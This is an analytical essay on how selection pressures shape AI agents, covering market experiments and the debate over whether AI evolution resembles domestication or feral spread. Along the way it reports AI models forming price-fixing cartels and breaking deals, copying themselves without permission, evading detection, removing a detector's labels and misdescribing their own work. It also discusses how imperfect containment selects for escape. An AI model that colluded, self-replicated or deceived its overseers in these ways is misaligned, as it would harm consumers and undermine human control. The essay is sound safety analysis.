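An October 2026 experiment comes closer to bounded aims because its agents differ in how much work they do before they stop. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers had no penalty, but every token an agent wrote cost 1.

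An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable agents at random, had the model reword that agent's prompt, and gave the new version to a replacement. The agents did not know the payment rule and received no feedback, so none could take it into account. In a third condition, there were no payments, and the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents each round.

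| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37%, then 94% | 312, then 443 |
| Charge per token | 37%, then 10% | 309, then 160 |
| Random replacement | 38%, then 67% | 310, then 383 |

With the same model and copying rule, the market with fines produced careful agents and the market with a token charge produced nearly useless ones. Prompts that spread under fines told the agent to double-check its calculations, while one that spread under the token charge began "You are a silent calculator". Neither market rewarded wrong answers, but agents that wrote less made more mistakes.

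Accuracy also rose under random replacement, though with only ten runs the rise could be due to chance. Rewording may therefore have contributed to the improvement under fines. Under the token charge, accuracy fell despite any tendency of rewording to raise it.

A market that fined mistakes and charged for tokens could favour either careful or silent agents. At the final averages, a careful agent writes 283 more tokens per answer than a silent one and makes 84 fewer mistakes per 100 answers. If each token costs 1 unit, the careful agent earns more when the fine per mistake is above about 337 units. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing such mixed markets.

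Selection took effect within a few generations. Under fines, an average of 0.74 agents went bankrupt each round, so fewer than 19 replacements were enough to change a population of 20. Turnover was higher under the token charge, at about two agents a round, and in eight of the ten runs every agent in the final population descended from a single original agent.

The silent calculators show that selection can favour agents that stop early when effort counts against them. They were not satisficers, however, because they were right only a tenth of the time, which is too seldom to be good enough.

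### Copying rules and turnover

The experiments also differ in how they turn payoffs into copies:

| Experiment | Trait that varied | Who gets copied | Share replaced at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Donation strategy | The richest half, whose strategies newcomers combine | 50% |
| Willis and colleagues, 2025, and Zúñiga Bolívar | Attitude | One player, with a chance proportional to payoff | 8% |
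| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | Model and attitude | A random user, more often if that user earned more | Up to 100% |
| Huynh and colleagues | Model | A random player, more often if that player earned more | One player |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompt | One of the five most profitable agents | 4% to 10% on average |

Replacing half the population at once could make selection much harsher. In the 2025 tournament with four players of each attitude, the aggressive ones earn the least. If every player earned exactly the average for its type, keeping only the top-earning half would eliminate aggression in one generation, whereas cloning players in proportion to payoff gives aggression a 14% chance of taking over. With eight aggressive players, both types earn the same, so survival would depend on luck under either rule.

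The 512-user simulation can replace many more users at once, but its selection is weak. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and a user copies someone who earned 0.1 more with a probability of 52.5% and someone who earned 0.1 less with a probability of 47.5%. If that gap stayed constant, the higher-earning type would need about 184 generations to grow from 1% to 99% of users, or about 47 if users were four times as sensitive to payoffs. When Willis and colleagues made users this sensitive, the Collective share generally fell, and larger groups still had worse outcomes than smaller ones.

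Under this kind of imitation, the units of payment can affect the result. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) notes that very small stakes make selection weak, so that different strategies coexist largely by chance. Multiplying every payoff by ten would strengthen selection in Huynh and colleagues' calculation, where the chance of copying another player depends on how many more units that player earned. It would change nothing in the simulation of 512 users, which rescales payoffs to run from 0 to 1, or in the 2025 tournament, where only the ratio of payoffs matters. Adding 10 to every payoff in that tournament would nearly remove selection, because a cooperative player's advantage from an equal start would fall from 19% to 3%.

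### Vending machines that compete for money

Business simulations have more realistic payoffs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. A model has to run a simulated vending business profitably for a year by ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. In Arena, the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location, and Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel.

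In 2026 Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete as sellers and let them email each other under pseudonyms. According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin on each bottle. If the cheapest seller won every customer, Sol's sales could have tripled.

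Sol broke the agreement, but Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in most of its runs and still underperformed.

None of these reports describes a restrained agent competing under equal conditions. The competitors were different commercial models, which differ in ability as well as conduct. In a fairer test, researchers would give two copies of one model the same money and suppliers, then tell one to earn as much as possible and the other to stop expanding once it made a set profit.

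Arena also has no generations, because nobody replaces the poorest business with a copy of the richest. If someone did, Opus 5 would probably spread at first. But it earned its $11,182 competing against Sol and Kimi K3. Three copies of Opus 5 on the same street might earn more by keeping prices high together, or less by undercutting one another.

### From games to markets

An agent's aggression doesn't show whether it is a maximizer. A maximizer that expects its opponent to punish defection will cooperate for most of a long match, because mutual cooperation earns 3 a round and mutual defection earns 1. A program that always defects follows a fixed rule without comparing options. The spread of cooperation in these tournaments is therefore no evidence that bounded agents are safe from maximizers, nor does the spread of selfish strategies in large groups show that maximizers win.

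The researchers also guaranteed that success led to copying, whereas in a market that depends on customers and developers. The 512-user simulation comes closest to modelling customers who follow one another's choices, but Willis and colleagues note that it leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and any preference unrelated to payoff. All three would slow the spread of a type with higher payoffs, and they could keep a bounded agent in use for years.

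Demand in the simulated markets was also fixed, so under the token charge the buyer kept paying 100 units for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. Customers who could check the answers would soon stop paying. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that some work is hard to check and that people often don't check the rest, so careless agents could last longer where work goes unchecked.

Their market would be easy to adapt to test bounded aims. Half the prompts could tell the agent to check its answer once and then stop, and the other half could tell it to keep checking until it was as sure as possible. If one check gave 95% accuracy using 450 tokens, and unlimited checking gave 98% using 900, the agent that kept checking would use 450 more tokens per answer to avoid three mistakes in every 100 answers. At 1 unit per token, it would earn more only if each mistake cost over 15,000 units.

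## The dispute over who controls copying

In these experiments, researchers chose the rule that turned success into copies. No one sets such a rule for AI agents as a whole. Developers decide which models to release, businesses decide which ones to run, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can make more copies. Since 2023 a few AI researchers, philosophers and biologists have argued in print about whether this resembles a farm, where people choose which animals breed, or the wild. Their subject is selfish AI, which differs from a maximizer.

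### Hendrycks on competition and selfishness

The dispute began when Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. He expects agents to vary because armies, companies and private users want different things. Inheritance, in his account, requires only that each version resemble the one before it, so it's enough to copy a file, imitate a rival's agent, or reuse an earlier agent's data and training tasks. Agents differ in fitness as long as people copy or imitate some more than others. Once AI development meets these conditions, Hendrycks says, the risk becomes "a question of degree".

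Copying matters in Hendrycks's argument mainly because it is fast. An agent could copy itself as quickly as its hardware allowed, whereas people need nine months to produce a child and about 20 years to raise one. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. A million generations in 80 years would mean a new one every 42 minutes. OpenAI's recent pace of about one release every eight weeks would produce roughly 520 in the same period. Extra copies of a released model don't count as new generations because they are identical. His figures therefore assume agents that change themselves, or design their successors, with hardly any human involvement.

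Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, doesn't understand what it is doing when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant. Similarly, if one AI system is easy to switch off and another has become part of a company's daily operations, the company will probably switch off the first.

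Hendrycks's argument that competition rewards such behaviour starts with the limits people put on their agents. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options. He therefore expects it to do better in general, even if it seldom uses the extra options.

Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs a month at £10 each. In five of those jobs, an illegal shortcut would save £200 per job but carry a 2% chance of a £5,000 fine. The expected fine is £100 per shortcut, so an agent willing to take all five expects to earn an extra £500 a month, or 5%. That gain disappears if 5% of its customers find out and leave, so being willing to break the law helps an agent only if it doesn't drive away too many customers.

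Hendrycks also considers why evolution sometimes produces altruism, and doubts that the same causes would protect people. Animals return favours, but an AI system far more capable than any human would get little in return for helping people. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems are more closely related to each other than to people.

One objection is that people choose which agents to copy, so the selection is artificial. Hendrycks replies that competition largely determines their choice. A company can select for restraint, but others may build less restrained agents that are more successful. He therefore drops the distinction between natural and artificial selection, citing Godfrey-Smith.

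### Farm animals and airlines

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied that Hendrycks had used two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning covers any population that meets Lewontin's conditions, so it includes both AI development and dog breeding. The narrow meaning covers only selection in the wild, where no one chooses which creatures breed, and the evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from there. Hendrycks needs the broad meaning to show that selection applies to AI and the narrow one to predict what selection will produce.

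They use a later idea of Godfrey-Smith's, which rates populations on several scales by how closely they resemble a clear case of Darwinian evolution. The scales include how accurately parents pass on their traits, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than accident. Empires are a marginal case, because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing. So are most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't mutate.

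Boudry and Friederich think AI development also differs from the clear cases. Engineers make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small random ones. Developers borrow features from rival products, so traits pass between families as well as from parent to child. Above all, people choose which systems to keep, with some understanding of what they are choosing.

Both sides can use the point about borrowing. Boudry and Friederich say it weakens selection because it tangles lines of descent. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to bacteria picking up antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, which lets them evolve faster. Borrowing could also help bounded agents survive. If a maximizer is ahead because of a better planning routine, a rival developer can copy the routine without the maximizer's aim and keep its own agent's stopping rule.

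*The Selfish Machine?* mainly compares selection among AI systems to domestication, which biologists usually define by who controls reproduction. Many breeds of dog are meek and obedient because their owners killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. This strong selection produced the opposite of selfishness, though other owners bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated system need not be safe, since an army that bred AI systems for killing would have complete control over their reproduction.

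The comparison answers Hendrycks's argument only if breeders competing in a market remain free to choose. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as evidence that they do. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and a bad accident can ruin an airline. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am.

Air passengers, however, are paying for their own safety. A company that hires an AI agent may never learn that the agent has harmed somebody else, and may not care if it finds out. Nuclear power, the other example, is closer to this case because a serious accident hurts people who never bought the electricity. It has also become very safe, but under regulation so strict that some analysts think the rules have held the industry back. Aviation shows that competition can reward safety when buyers want it, but the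 nuclear case suggests that someone has to impose the standard when the harm falls on outsiders.

Boudry and Friederich agree with much of what Hendrycks says about AI systems that reproduce without supervision. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. If AI systems copied themselves and competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to become selfish and domineering, as Hendrycks fears. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would again not be blind.

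### Many people choosing

In April 2026, *Evolvable AI*, a *PNAS* paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, argued that AI systems might be close to escaping in this way. It introduced the terms "breeder" for settings where humans control reproduction and "ecosystem" for settings where they do not. Its examples of an ecosystem include Tierra, with its cheats and parasites.

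Against Boudry and Friederich, they argue that domestication assumes somebody is in charge. When developers publish weights and ready-made templates for agents, copying and modifying them is easy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what spreads. In a passage Boudry quotes in his reply, they say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry answers that the situation resembles husbandry with many farmers. Thousands of people shaped medieval Europe's crops and the breeds of dog without a central plan, often without thinking about the long-term effect, and he still counts the result as domestication. He adds that varied breeders should produce varied breeds, making it less likely that one selfish type will take over. His Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) restates the general point that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and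 on who controls reproduction.

Many breeders produce variety only if they want different things, as shepherds and hunters did. Businesses buying AI agents may mostly want the same thing, such as cheap and reliable work, in which case a thousand independent choices have much the same effect as one. Most new derivative models on Hugging Face came to be based on Qwen, even though nobody coordinates the developers there.

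Breeders may also compete with each other, so that selection acts on them too, which is a bigger problem for Boudry's comparison. A company with a less profitable agent can lose its business to competitors, whereas a household with a gentle dog doesn't lose its home to neighbours with a fierce one. Suppose 90 of 100 equally large delivery companies prefer restrained agents and ten prefer aggressive ones. If each company serves its own town, the split can last as long as the preferences do. If they all compete and the aggressive companies' business grows by 20% a year relative to the others', those companies will have 90% of the market after about 24 years, without any company changing its preference.

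Cheap copying could make selection among agents much faster, since a losing company can replace all its agents at once. If customers prefer restraint, the aggressive companies would be the ones to switch.

By the definitions used here, a market is still a breeder setting, because people decide which systems to copy. But each company sets a standard only for itself, and it can lose out to competitors if it chooses the wrong one. Hendrycks is right about this, and it makes Boudry's comparison with medieval farmers less reassuring than it sounds. It doesn't follow that selfish agents will do best in a market, since the profitable agent may be an obedient one. Unlike an ecosystem, a market also has people whom a government can fine. If the fine in the earlier example rose from £5,000 to £10,000, the expected cost of an illegal shortcut would equal the £200 it saves, so no company could expect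 to gain by taking it.

Müller and colleagues also argue that selection acts at several stages. A developer may choose a docile model, but the platforms that distribute it may prefer whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may prefer whatever is best at attacking computers. Boudry replies that these are all human choices, and compares the resulting harm to that of cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. He is right that this is not blind selection, but whether the people at the later stages count as breeders hardly matters for predicting which agents will spread.

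The effects of successive stages of selection multiply. Suppose a developer makes half as many copies of an attention-seeking agent as of a plain one, a platform then recommends each copy three times as often, and users keep it for 90% as long. Its overall advantage is 0.5 × 3 × 0.9, or 1.35, so it spreads more than the plain agent despite the developer's preference. If the developer makes no copies, the product is zero, but developers can block an agent this way only while its weights are private.

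### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues have another objection to the comparison with farm animals, and it would apply even if one careful breeder controlled everything. They say people bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect how easy they are to control, such as coat colour or the taste of milk. AI developers select for intelligence, which may make a system harder to control.

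Boudry replies that programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for skill, and that these programs are far better than any human player but no harder to switch off. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically produces a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent with access to email, money and other computers has far more ways to act on a bad aim, or to do damage while pursuing a good one.

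Müller and colleagues may also have chosen the wrong traits for their farm comparison. Dog breeders selected for obedience itself, and a developer can do the same while also selecting for intelligence. The biologists have a better argument that the developer may not be able to measure obedience as well as it measures intelligence. They say models already show "deceptive competence", which makes it difficult to tell which systems are safe.

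Boudry thinks it is too early to call this deception, because models learn from human writing and will continue a story about a rogue AI if the prompt sounds like one. He also notes that when laboratories find such behaviour, they train the next model to avoid it, so deceiving people lowers a model's fitness. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it described its own work inaccurately, fits this account. But laboratories can only penalise deception they detect, so testing that catches crude deception and misses subtle deception will favour the subtle kind.

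Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent that hides its selfishness to pass a test must already be selfish, so the hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also say that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without developers ever responding. The first point is sound for deliberate scheming, but it doesn't cover an agent that passes for some other reason, as the coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine may have done when it removed its detector's labels.

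### Containment that selects for escape

Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI to select for whatever gets around it. Antibiotics have the same effect on bacteria, killing most of them but leaving the resistant ones to multiply.

For example, suppose a million copies of a program are spreading, and 100 of them are of a type that is hard to find. Each search removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the elusive ones. After three searches, about one ordinary copy and 12 elusive ones are left. If the survivors can copy themselves, nearly all of the next generation will be elusive, but if they can't, a few more searches will probably remove them all. Imperfect control is therefore much more dangerous in an ecosystem than in a breeder setting.

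*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, concludes that humans must have centralized, "absolute and complete" control over the reproduction of AI systems. This would be very hard to achieve for open-weight models, since millions of copies are already on private computers.

Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate and thinks some will probably get loose eventually. But he expects a long contest between attackers and defenders, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AI systems help hunt the feral ones. He notes that parasites seldom wipe out their hosts and that decades of computer viruses have not caused a catastrophe.

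Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution. Some viruses change their own code, but most copy themselves without mutating, and people write the new ones. The history of viruses is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because it offers little evidence of what would happen if software could improve itself between one search and the next.

### The letters of July 2026

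Boudry then wrote to *PNAS* that the biologists' view of how close AI is to dangerous evolution was "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended the claim that even breeding under human control can go wrong. They argued that as AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by how they behave, and tests may not reveal a rare but catastrophic failure.

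Copying makes this problem worse. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the developer then runs a million copies and each does ten tasks a day, they will cause about 100 disasters a day, without any selection and even though every copy matches the design the developer approved.

Müller and colleagues also cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission. They do not regard this copying as a product of evolution, but they think it could open the way to an ecosystem setting. For such a setting to produce new kinds of agent, the copies would also have to differ in ways they passed on, and find enough hardware to keep running.

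The rest of their reply is mainly about what to do under uncertainty. They invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They conclude that governments should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That could justify regulation even if Boudry is right about the present state of AI, so it doesn't settle who is right. They also give weight to the fact that they share Hendrycks's intuition, although they say in the full title of their letter that the threat is too grave to leave to intuition.

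Eight days later, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complained that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is of little use to a regulator who can't measure it. They suggest checking every agent, along with the software around it, for five properties:

1. It can copy itself or start new instances without approval.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or other changes persist from one version to the next.
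3. Something generates variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
4. Some pressure selects among the variants, such as test scores, market performance or the ability to evade controls.
5. It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

Many commercial agents already have the last four properties. Developers build each version partly from earlier ones, train several variants, keep those that sell or score well, and connect them to the internet. Only the first property would separate a breeder setting from an ecosystem. Regulators could measure it as the share of running copies that no person had approved. That share would be zero on a well-run farm and close to 100% in Tierra.

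Rana and Singh call for thresholds, but they mostly propose prohibitions and safeguards, such as a ban on unsupervised deployment and versions that a developer can revoke. They also want developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of every prompt, tool library, adapter and merged model. These records would be more informative than the ones on Hugging Face, but they still wouldn't include how hard each version pursues its goal. If developers also measured this trait, researchers could estimate both terms of the Price equation for it.

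### Selfish agents and maximizers

Selfishness in Hendrycks's sense is about spreading, whereas a maximizer's goal may have nothing to do with spreading. An agent can be either one without being the other:

| | Maximizer | Not a maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | An agent that does whatever it expects will produce the most copies of itself | A parasite in Tierra, which follows fixed instructions |
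| Not selfish | A chess program that plays the move it rates highest and does nothing to stay in use | An agent that books the first acceptable flight and stops |

Hendrycks thinks that taking a goal to extremes can lower an agent's fitness, so he does not predict that maximizers will win. He expects the AI system in the thought experiment that tries to turn everything into paperclips to do badly among rivals without such a "senseless" obsession. Hoarding power can also lower fitness, because an agent may spread further by giving resources to its offspring. Boudry and Friederich doubt that the market will even favour selfishness, and Müller and colleagues warn of cheats, parasites and deceivers, which need not maximize anything.

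Hendrycks comes closest to arguing against bounded aims when he discusses agents that are willing to break the law, because he says that limits cost an agent money. Even so, a maximizer can have strict limits and choose the best legal option, while an agent without scruples can stop at the first result that is good enough.

In a breeder setting, maximizers spread if the people choosing agents want them, or if competition punishes people who don't. In an ecosystem setting, a bounded aim directly disadvantages an agent only if it limits the agent's copying, as in Bostrom's nanobot example.

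Maximizers might still gain indirectly. Many writers on AI risk argue that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay in operation, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. Boudry considers this argument weak and speculative. If it is right, it probably applies more strongly to maximizers, because an agent looking for the cheapest possible fare can always gain by continuing to look, while one that needs only an acceptable flight is finished once it has booked one. Maximizers would then be selfish more often than bounded agents, and would benefit from any selection for selfishness.

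That would make maximizers more common without necessarily eliminating bounded agents. Suppose a population has 50 maximizers, of which 30 are selfish, and 50 bounded agents, of which ten are selfish. Selfish agents of both kinds leave 1.3 copies each round, the others leave 0.8, and the copies are exact. After one round, maximizers make up 55% of the population. Their share keeps rising until the unselfish agents have almost disappeared, then levels off at 75%. The remaining quarter are selfish bounded agents, which leave as many copies as the selfish maximizers do, so selection no longer reduces their share.
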